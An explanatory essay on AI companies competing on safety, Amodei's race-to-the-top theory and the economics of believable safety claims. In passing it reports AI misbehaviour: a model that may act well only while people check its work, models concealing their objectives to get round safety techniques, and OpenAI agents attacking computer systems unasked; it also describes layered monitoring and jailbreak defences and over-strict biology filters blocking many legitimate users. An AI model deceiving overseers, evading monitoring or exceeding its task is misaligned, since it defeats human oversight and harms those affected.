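# Safety as a brand differentiator and the race-to-the-top theory

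## Background: the companies and the kinds of safety they compete on

Safety differentiation means competing for customers, staff, investors or political support by looking safer than rivals. Among artificial intelligence companies, Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, relies on it most openly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that once the market rewards one company's responsible conduct, rivals have a reason to match it, which he calls the race to the top. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because its rivals might.

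The competitors are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic's main American rivals are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (owned by SpaceX) and Meta. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba compete with all of them, often by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

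### What the labs sell, and to whom

Frontier labs sell access to their models in several forms. A software company can connect its own product to a model through an interface called an API and pay for what it uses. An office can buy subscriptions to a chat application. Labs also increasingly sell agents, programs in which the model carries out a multi-step task by itself, opening files and running other software. Anthropic's product line roughly follows this pattern. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Claude Platform for companies that build their own applications, Claude Code for programming, and Claude Cowork for other office work.

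Anthropic and OpenAI both earn most of their revenue from businesses. Businesses accounted for more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in mid-2026, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. OpenAI initially relied more on consumers. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, when *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) described OpenAI adding video-making and shopping features for them. A year later, OpenAI's business sales had overtaken its consumer sales, according to *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. The two companies therefore now compete for many of the same corporate buyers. Anthropic has the higher revenue, with about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

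Governments are also customers. NASA engineers used Claude Code to plan a drive by the Perseverance rover on Mars. Governments can also be difficult customers. By mid-2026, Anthropic was fighting the US government in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* ranked the dispute as the most prominent risk for Anthropic's future shareholders.

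### How Anthropic came out of OpenAI

OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an API, in 2020. On 29 December of that year, OpenAI (2020) announced the departure of Dario Amodei, the vice president who had led its GPT-3 project. His sister Daniela, OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, left to found Anthropic with him, and at least nine other employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. When it announced on 28 May that it had raised $124 million, Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company".

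Accounts of the split all mention safety but differ on what went wrong. In Kahn's account, the founders worried that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Amodei has since said, according to The Decoder, that he left because he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not because of technical disagreements. In a 2026 interview reported by Business Today (2026), he again cited a lack of trust, along with a different vision.

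Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early statement of the new company's purpose. It argues that the most serious safety problems may appear only in models near human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It concludes that researchers without such models cannot do much of the work that matters, so someone has to build an organisation that has large models and puts safety first. Large models are expensive, though, and Amodei told Kahn that the founders at first had no idea how they would make money. Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, then began to release it about a year later, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

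Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, states that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board.

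### Four things that go by the name of safety

A lab that advertises safety may be offering any of four different kinds of safety. Suppose a bank wants a model to read loan applications, answer customers' questions on its website and, as an agent, reconcile accounts between its internal systems. It will encounter all four kinds when choosing a model. The example is realistic, since Anthropic has sold Claude for Financial Services since July 2025, and an executive at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce toward Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure.

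The bank will probably ask first about reliability and data protection. It wants to know whether the model copies the applicant's income correctly from the form or makes a figure up, and whether customers' records stay private. The bank signs the contract and has every reason to care, because it and its customers bear the harm if something goes wrong. It can test reliability by running the model on several thousand old applications, for which it already knows the right answers, and counting the mistakes. Data protection is harder to inspect from outside, so the bank has to rely on audits, certificates and contract terms, though a serious leak is usually discovered. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, described the selling point to Kahn as a yes-or-no question of whether the model does what the customer asked. In practice the bank gets a low error rate but no guarantee,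 and Rijo notes that Anthropic still lists fabricated outputs among the risks in its prospectus.

Another kind of safety is the refusal of harmful requests. Some visitors to the bank's website will try to make its chatbot write hate speech or give away confidential information. If they succeed, the output hurts the people it targets and embarrasses the bank and the lab. Anyone with an account can test a model's refusals by typing a harmful request and reading the reply. Kahn found that many business customers believe Claude is harder than its rivals to push past its limits. Much of the early progress came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training shifts the model toward the answers they prefer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) judged the method reasonably effective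 at preventing offensive replies. RLHF also makes a model more helpful with ordinary requests, so even a lab that cares only about sales has reason to use it.

Safeguards against catastrophic misuse deal with a much rarer user, one who wants help with a biological weapon or with an attack on critical infrastructure. Here the public at large bears the harm. The bank has no special stake in the matter: an engineered epidemic would hurt it, but no more than it would hurt a competitor that had bought from a careless lab. It may even lose a little when a filter blocks a legitimate question. In October 2024 Anthropic described the defences it was planning, in four layers:

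- controls on access, under which only partners that pass a check can get looser safeguards;
- classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen requests and answers in real time;
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and hands suspicious ones to a stronger model;
- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get around a model's safeguards.

Outsiders can see some of this. Independent testers can attack the filters and publish what they find, and Anthropic has disclosed some of the abuse it caught, including Chinese hackers who used Claude to break into infrastructure networks in Vietnam. But a lab has good reason to hide the details of its defences from attackers. It is also hard to tell whether safeguards have prevented a disaster, since in most years no such disaster happens at labs with weak safeguards either.

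Alignment concerns whether the model has the aims its developers intend. In *Core views*, Anthropic uses chess to explain why this is hard to judge. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice is unlikely to spot a grandmaster's, and people who supervise a system more competent than themselves are in the novice's position. At the bank, the problem would arise with the agent. Suppose it reconciles accounts for six months of trials without a fault. Training may have given the model the aims its developers intended, or some other aim that produces the same good conduct only while people are checking the work. The clean record can't show which, because both explanations predict it.

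Today's agents might harm the bank by producing work that looks complete but isn't, while far more capable systems could harm everyone, including people who never bought a model. The lab is not much better able than the bank to tell whether alignment has succeeded. Anthropic warned in 2023 that if alignment turns out to be essentially unsolvable, the evidence might look reassuring until very powerful systems exist.

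### Visible and hidden work

Visible safety work produces results that outsiders can observe, such as refusals, data protection, certifications and published policies. Hidden alignment work concerns whether a model has the aims its developers intend, which outsiders cannot readily check. Safeguards against catastrophic misuse fall between the two, since outsiders can test the filters but can hardly measure the disasters they prevent.

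A lab can publish every detail of an alignment method and still leave readers unable to tell whether it worked on the model they are about to buy. Some of what researchers call alignment does have effects that customers can see. In a 2023 statement, Anthropic distinguished "alignment capabilities", meaning training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, from "alignment science", which examines whether models are really aligned and whether the methods will still work on stronger models. The company said the training methods are often economically valuable. RLHF is one of them, and a customer notices its effects within minutes. Customers are unlikely to notice alignment science, and its most important finding could well be a problem with a product that seemed to be working.

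### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do at stated danger levels. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. The original design is a set of if-then rules. The company names a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with developing chemical or biological weapons, and the safeguards required for a model that crosses it. It then tests its models at intervals to see whether they have crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of revisions, in which it admits some lapses. In October 2024, for example, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Version 3.0, a complete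 rewrite in February 2026, introduced the Risk Report, a recurring public assessment of the overall risk from Anthropic's models. The bank can read all of this before it signs, but while it will learn what Anthropic has committed to do, it will learn rather little about the particular model on offer.

A bank assessing a model's alignment can read its system card, the report in which the lab describes the model's tests, behaviour and risks. Readers depend on both the lab's honesty and the quality of its tests, which are not always conclusive. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that the models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that the assessments had become more subjective than it would like. The threshold matters for alignment because, once a model crossed it, the Responsible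 Scaling Policy then in force required Anthropic to identify the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. The bank could read both documents and still have to trust Anthropic's judgement.

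### The question

Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for an AI company to do safety research, which were a better reputation with customers and recruits, compliance with regulation, and a more useful product. They left out the values of staff and leaders, partly because companies may become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grow. The desire for a more useful product gives a lab reason to work on reliability, but much less reason to study whether a model that already satisfies its customers has the right aims. Where no law requires that research, the incentive to do it has to come more from reputation.

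A bank that picks Claude because it makes few errors and refuses abusive requests pays a company that also employs alignment researchers. The sale does not require the company to spend the money on alignment research, and even if it did spend it that way, the bank could not tell whether the research had succeeded. It is unclear whether a reputation based on the kinds of safety buyers can observe can fund work they cannot evaluate.

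## What the race-to-the-top theory claims

In Dario Amodei's theory, people other than customers can also reward safety work, and some may matter more than customers do. His fullest statement of the theory, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), describes three ways one company's good conduct could spread to the rest of the industry. If the company publishes a safety technique, others can use it. If it adopts a responsible practice, talented people will want to work there, and rivals will feel pressure to match the practice. If it publishes detailed risk analyses, society can oversee the industry better. Amodei argues that a company that did all this could make the total risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist.

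Published techniques can spread without any competition over safety, since a rival may adopt a free method because it works. Published risk analyses work by influencing voters, journalists and legislators, and a university could produce some of them. Recruitment is the part of the theory most like a race, because a rival that ignores the safety practice loses people it wants to hire. Amodei also explains this part in the most detail.

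### The recruitment mechanism

Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When one of these candidates accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of X. He says the other companies almost always become much more interested in X after a few candidates have done this. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

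He had told the same story two years earlier with interpretability as his example, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model and why it gives the answers it does. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, worked on it with one of the company's early teams. The work had no commercial application for three or four years, but it attracted recruits.

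Suppose a researcher has offers from Anthropic and from a rival with no interpretability team. She has read Anthropic's papers, so she takes its offer and tells the rival's recruiter why. One such conversation has little effect, but after the fifth, the recruiter can tell the managers that they are losing hires because they have no such team. If the managers decide that a team would cost less than losing more people, they set one up, and Anthropic loses its advantage in hiring. In 2024, Amodei accepted this consequence and said that the company then has to "invent some new thing" that others are not yet doing.

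The managers' calculation limits which practices can spread in this way. If the rival loses twenty researchers a year over X and would pay $2 million to have each of them instead of the next-best candidate, X is worth up to $40 million a year to the rival. That may well cover an interpretability team. But if a rival with revenue like Anthropic's, about $17 billion a quarter, lost even 1% of one quarter's revenue by holding back a flagship model, it would lose about $170 million. The figures for the researchers are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic.

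The message that reaches the rival may also be wrong. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calls the dynamic "cool" but worries that candidates will cite X to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would leave rivals with an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care about it, though he thinks the effects are usually good. Amodei also prompts the message, and it comes only from people who accepted his offer. Those who chose Anthropic for the pay have no particular reason to send it.

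Amodei compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He argues that people underestimate them because they happen implicitly and in many places at once. That would also make them hard to check, and the evidence for the mechanism is mostly Amodei's own recollection. His 2024 account also says that interpretability spread because some companies found Anthropic's work inspiring and some worried about looking less responsible. The growth of interpretability teams elsewhere therefore doesn't measure how much the candidates' messages mattered.

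If the mechanism works, it could reward some hidden alignment work. Researchers choosing an employer can often judge an interpretability paper that a bank could not, and Amodei told Fridman that researchers "look at substance". But they can judge the quality of published research much better than they can judge whether it made the company's models safer. The rival learns only which practice it lacks, and it can satisfy the next candidate by hiring a respected team, whether or not that team influences the models it sells.

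### How the theory has changed since 2024

In the 2024 interview, Amodei defined the race to the top as pushing other companies to do the right thing by setting an example. He traced the idea to his departure from OpenAI. He said that arguing with people who have a different vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave, run "a clean experiment" and let others copy whatever works. He did not mind who won, so long as everyone copied everyone else's good practices. In March 2025 he described the years since the split in much the same way, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

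By November 2026 he put more weight on being ahead. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company because it can pull others upward more strongly, though a company that is behind can still have some effect. This gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead, which the earlier version of the theory did not, but it is consistent with the claim that it doesn't matter who wins in the end.

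The practices he wants others to match have also become more expensive. A company can set up an interpretability team or publish a safety framework by itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, added a demand that companies slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, so that work on safety can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps:

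1. Each frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei presents the whole plan as a way to encourage a race to the top, but Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. The second step needs the whole industry, and he notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

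Law has become more central to his argument as a result. He already wanted narrowly targeted regulation in 2024. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard. The November essay outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following that framework. He still hopes that rivals will copy these measures, but he now also wants a law that would require them to.

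### Three arguments that are easy to confuse with it

Amodei rejects the common reading that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. That plan would require Anthropic to win, and its rivals' habits would matter much less. The race to the top could succeed even if Anthropic fell behind, provided that its rivals had already adopted its practices. But Amodei also holds views that favour a careful lab building powerful AI first. He expects well-made AI to be among the best defences against carelessly made AI, and he says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both would be reasons for Anthropic to compete at the frontier even if no rival copied it, so neither supports the claim that rivals do.

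Size can also bring political influence. Governments listen to a company with Anthropic's revenue, and would listen to a careless company of the same size. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the September plan. But he objects to Amodei proposing it, because Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. That is a good reason to be wary of Anthropic's influence, but it has little bearing on whether rivals match its safety practices.

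Finally, a voluntary practice can become the model for a law. Anthropic hoped for this when it published its RSP in 2023, and it now counts laws in California and New York that require safety frameworks as partial successes of the policy. But if a lab publishes a framework because California requires one, the change comes from regulation rather than from the competition the theory describes. The two causes can be difficult to separate. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, a White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry. A rival that admits evaluators next year might be copying Anthropic or trying to please the White House.

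### Five premises

The theory depends on five premises. The first four apply to one practice at a time, so they can all be true of interpretability teams but false of slower development. The fifth is about Anthropic's existence as a competitor.

1. A lab can adopt the practice and stay competitive. The clearest evidence against this would be a careful lab that fell behind and could no longer pay for frontier models. Anthropic has taken some risks of this kind. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that holding back the first Claude, just before ChatGPT appeared, had "real commercial consequences", and the company still grew larger than OpenAI by revenue. His November essay disclosed a more recent delay in training, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported. A lab might also stay competitive by declining the practices that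 cost most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that it will host embedded evaluators but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. By his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. The premise therefore looks much safer for evaluators than for pacing.

2. People whose choices matter can see the practice and reward it. These people include recruits, customers, investors and journalists. The premise would be in trouble if researchers with equally good offers chose the safer lab no more often than chance, or if buyers looked only at price and ability. It would also fail if people rewarded a convincing imitation as readily as the real practice. Interpretability makes a useful test because customers had no product to reward for years, so the reward must have come mainly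 from recruits and from Anthropic's wider reputation. Researchers who turned Anthropic down would be better witnesses here than those who joined.

3. Rivals respond by matching it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, which is the sequence the theory predicts. The sequence alone proves little, since they may have had similar plans already. Evidence against the premise would include rivals that ignored the practice, adopted it only when a law required it, or won customers by advertising its absence. Amodei's talk of an experiment doesn't help much. There is one Anthropic and one OpenAI, and if the theory is right they make a poor comparison, because OpenAI has been copying the treatment. Internal documents or former employees' accounts that linked a rival's decision to Anthropic would be stronger evidence. Influence also runs in both directions,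 and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic sometimes follows others.

4. What they match reduces serious risk. A rival can copy the form of a practice without its effect, for example by publishing a framework with thresholds that no model will ever reach. A practice can also disappoint the lab that invented it. Anthropic had hoped that its capability thresholds would help companies and governments agree on when models had become dangerous. In February 2026 it reported that this had largely failed, because its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Mowshowitz goes further and calls Anthropic's version of the top "woefully inadequate", in which case rivals could match every practice and remain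 dangerous. Alignment is the hardest case. Amodei counts OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, as an example of the race to the top. Anyone can read the document, but few people can find out whether the models have the aims it describes.

5. The gain exceeds the harm done by adding a strong competitor. Amodei's own standard of comparison is a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Signs that Anthropic had led rivals to develop models faster would count against the premise, especially if the practices they copied were minor ones. Amodei admits to "a real tension" here, since a leading company also accelerates the field. He believes the record justifies the strategy overall and says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to the top and one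 to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that it draws rivals into both. If the race to the top also works from second place, as Amodei says, Mowshowitz sees less reason for Anthropic to lead the other one.

### The adoption problem

Even if all five premises hold, some developers may remain unsafe. In April 2025, Adler argued in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* that competition can create pressure to be safer without ensuring that nobody acts unsafely. The adoption problem, as he calls it, is getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices. His example is Meta, which published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. He proposes to "lift up the floor" with minimum safety practices for all frontier developers.

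The objection matters most for dangers that a single lab could cause. If five labs each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10%. If three of the labs became perfectly safe, that chance would fall to about 4%, and those three could not lower it further by changing their own models.

Amodei had used almost the same example five months before Adler's post. He told Fridman that for some dangers, it doesn't help if three out of five companies are safe and the other two are not. He also said that nobody should trust companies to keep their voluntary plans if left to themselves. The best reply on his behalf is that the race to the top was never supposed to be enough. It only has to leave the world safer than it would be without Anthropic, and in the example it does, since it removes more than half of the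 risk. It may also make the minimum standard easier to enact, because legislators can see that a practice is workable once several companies follow it. Those companies also have a reason to want the same rule for everyone else. Amodei complained in the same interview that uneven standards were unfair to the companies that had made the effort.

This is a fair answer to the criticism that the theory claims too much. But it relies on governments to deal with the remaining developers, and Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that government action on AI safety had moved slowly. A national law also has limited power over developers abroad, which is why Amodei's plan includes an understanding with authoritarian governments. Recruitment does little to influence the remaining developers, because it puts pressure only on labs that compete with Anthropic for people who care about safety. The labs most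 likely to ignore a safety practice are probably those whose recruits never ask about it.

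## When a claim to be safer can be believed

The race to the top depends on recruits, customers and investors being able to tell a careful lab from one that only claims to be careful. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly using the examples of used cars, job applicants and repairs, and have a fairly clear account of when a buyer should believe a seller. That account helps in judging a public argument from October 2026, in which Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin, each listed nine things Anthropic had done.

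### What a buyer can find out

Nelson (1970), in *Information and Consumer Behavior*, sorted product qualities by when a buyer can judge them. The colour of a coat is a search quality, because a shopper can see it before paying. The taste of canned tuna is an experience quality, because the shopper has to buy a can and open it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge in ordinary use even after the purchase. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased, and finding out would take further expert advice. A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge without such advice.

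For the bank choosing a model, refusals are a search quality and everyday errors are largely an experience quality. The model's aims are a credence quality, and an unusually hard one to judge. Darby and Karni wrote largely about repairs, where the mechanic who recommends a new gearbox also sells gearboxes. The mechanic knows whether the old gearbox works, so the customer only needs to find an honest mechanic. The bank needs more than an honest lab, because the lab itself may not know whether its model is aligned.

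Anthropic has told investors that this could get worse. In its share prospectus, it warns that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### Why careful sellers may drop out

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In a dollar version of his example, used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so there is a single price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average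 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, more of the good cars leave the market and the average value falls again. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

Unlike a car owner, a lab chooses the quality of what it sells. Suppose serious alignment work that buyers can't see adds $15 to the cost of each account, and a buyer would pay $20 extra to be sure of getting it. She thinks half the labs do the work, so she will pay any of them $10 extra. The labs that do it lose $5 an account, and the others gain $10. As more labs drop the work, she lowers her guess about how many still do it and pays less. People will still buy models, mainly for what they can do, but labs may stop doing the hidden work. Even $20 is probably too high, since much of the harm from a misaligned model could fall on people other than the buyer.

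Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licences can all counteract the problem. Guarantees work better for faulty car parts than for catastrophes. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so it is hard to see who would back a promise to pay for one. Licences need a government to issue them. Without government licensing, a careful lab has to rely on its brand name or on doing things that a careless lab would not bother to do.

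### Signals that only a sincere lab would send

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could recognise able applicants when everyone claims to be able. In his simplest model, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one is worth 1. Education teaches them nothing useful, but it takes the able worker half as much effort. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a degree and 1 to anyone without, and the effort of getting a degree is equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for the able worker and 1.5 for the less able worker. The able worker gains 0.25 by studying, while the less able worker would lose 0.5 and so doesn't study. Employers can then trust the degree, but only because it takes less able workers more effort. If it took everyone the effort equivalent to 0.75, everyone would get a degree and employers couldn't use it to identify able workers.

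A costly signal is an action that is informative because a company without the claimed quality would not find it worth the cost. Labs may differ more in what they value than in their costs, but the arithmetic is much the same. Suppose a safety practice costs 10, and a sincere lab values it at 4 for its own sake, while an insincere lab cares only about the market's reward. If the reward is 8, the sincere lab gets 12 for 10 and adopts the practice. The insincere lab would get only 8 for 10, so it declines, and outsiders can infer that a lab with the practice is sincere. If the reward rises to 12, the sincere lab comes out 6 ahead and the insincere lab 2 ahead, so both adopt the practice and outsiders can no longer use it to tell them apart. If the reward is below 6, neither lab adopts it.

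A lab can't get safety differentiation and a race to the top from the same practice at the same time. Anthropic can stand out through the practice only while the reward is between 6 and 10, which is too little for insincere rivals to adopt it. Once the reward passes 10, those rivals adopt it too, and the practice is no longer evidence of sincerity. The two effects can happen one after the other, which is roughly how Amodei describes interpretability, which first attracted recruits to Anthropic and then spread. Once every lab has an interpretability team, recruits may still punish a lab that closes its team, but they have no reason to reward one for having it.

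How much the lost information matters depends on the practice. A well-built filter that blocks questions about nerve agents works whether or not the lab that installed it cares about the risk. But an insincere lab can hire an alignment team and ignore its findings.

### What a good name can protect

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explained why a company might maintain quality even if no court could force it to. Buyers pay more than the product costs to make, and the company keeps earning that margin for as long as they trust it. If it secretly cuts quality, it saves money for a while and then loses the margin for good. It will keep its promise if the future margin is worth more than the saving. They assumed that buyers discover bad quality after the purchase and tell one another about it. That assumption is reasonable for products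 such as tuna.

Suppose a lab could save 30 by skimping on some safety practice, but would lose a good name worth 200 if caught. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the expected loss is 200 × *p*, which is more than 30 only when *p* is above 15%. A lab that skimps on data protection might face a 50% chance of a leak that customers hear about. Its expected loss is then 100, so the risk to its name protects customers well. If the lab skimps on checking whether its model has hidden aims, the chance of being caught might be 5%. The expected loss is then only 10, and the name would have to be worth more than 600 to deter the lab.

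Delayed discovery weakens the deterrent. If discovery would come ten years later and the lab discounts the future at 10% a year, a loss of 200 counts as about 77 today, and the chance of being caught has to exceed 39% to deter the lab. Embedded evaluators could help by raising that chance. But a lab with a valuable reputation also has something to lose by admitting a fault that nobody else has found.

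### Two lists of nine

The October argument grew out of a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the draft too weak for a company with Anthropic's image. Anthropic responded to its critics, but according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Calvin, the chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that the response still did not engage with the heart of the issue. Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine of its actions. Two days later, Amodei answered on X with nine decisions from the past year that, he said, had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He linked to this answer in his November essay as evidence of the company's sacrifices.

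Amodei argues that the costs on his list far outweigh Calvin's complaints. In Spence's terms, the size of a cost matters less than whether a company that cared only about money would have paid it too. It also matters who could see the decision, because people can't reward a decision they don't know about.

### The Mythos delay

Anthropic first had models of its Mythos class in February 2026. They were very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company did not release them to the public until it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in important software. The partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software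 would also get access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by the beginning of June, and announced places for about 150 more organisations. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with strict safeguards, to the public.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He did not estimate the lost revenue, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news report, pointed out. A rough estimate can start from Mowshowitz's figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. That was 45% higher than three months before, which implies about $11.6 billion for April to June. If a public Mythos-class model would have added a tenth to the April to June revenue (the tenth is a guess), the delay cost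 more than $1 billion in one quarter. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by the time of its October filing, so it could probably afford this, but a company that cares only about money would still have no reason to give up $1 billion.

The restriction was publicly visible from April. Few outsiders could have rewarded Anthropic for the weeks before that because, according to 凤凰网, Amodei disclosed the full four months only in October.

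Even an insincere company would have had some reasons to wait. Project Glasswing brought publicity and closer ties with very large customers, and Anthropic would have suffered badly if criminals had used its newest model for a wave of break-ins. Ordinary testing would have taken some of the four months anyway. Still, an insincere company would probably have started selling to ordinary businesses sooner, while it was ahead. The restriction also made sense to at least one independent observer. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that it "sounds necessary to me".

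The lead that Anthropic gave up was real but short. In October it said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after February, so the delay used up half or more of Anthropic's lead over that model in this skill. Whatever Anthropic's motives were, defenders still benefit from any repairs they made in the meantime. This is one of the better signals among the nine decisions, though only about cyberattacks.

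### The biology filters

Amodei says that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are strict enough for biologists to joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use the strictness as a selling point against the company. He says the safeguards are strict because trials of how much the models help people with dangerous biology produced worrying results, and because Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

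A filter of this kind mostly stops harmless people, because almost everyone who asks a model about biology is harmless. Suppose that one biology conversation in 100,000 comes from someone planning an attack, and that a filter catches 99% of these people but also stops 2% of everyone else. In a million conversations, it would catch nearly all of the ten attackers and stop about 20,000 innocent people, or about 2,000 for every attacker. A lab can stop fewer innocent people by loosening the filter, but it then risks missing an attacker. Anthropic chose a filter that stops many innocent people. When the filter on Fable 5 is triggered, the system passes the request to a weaker model, so a scientist with a legitimate question gets a worse answer than she paid for.

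Customers notice straight away when the filter stops them, and outside testers can probe it. A company that cared only about money would want some filter, since an attack carried out with its model's help could ruin it. It would be less likely to keep one so strict that rivals could advertise against it, because blocked customers complain immediately and preventing an attack wins no new ones. The strictness is therefore fairly good evidence of sincerity, though part of it was imprecision. According to 凤凰网, an update in August cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests, while keeping limits on research with both peaceful and military uses. If the new filter is just as safe, most of the earlier handovers added no protection. Anthropic still accepted them for two months before it had a better filter.

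### The other seven decisions

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists all nine of Amodei's decisions. The remaining seven vary a good deal in how much they reveal.

| Decision | What it cost Anthropic | Who could see it | Why an insincere company might do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting California's SB 53 and other state laws | Political goodwill, when AI regulation was unpopular | Legislators and the press | The law binds its rivals too |
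| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Little, unless a law follows | Everyone | Essays are cheap |
| Refusing some military and surveillance uses, which led to the Pentagon dispute | Federal business, and perhaps other customers | Everyone | Some recruits and customers approve |
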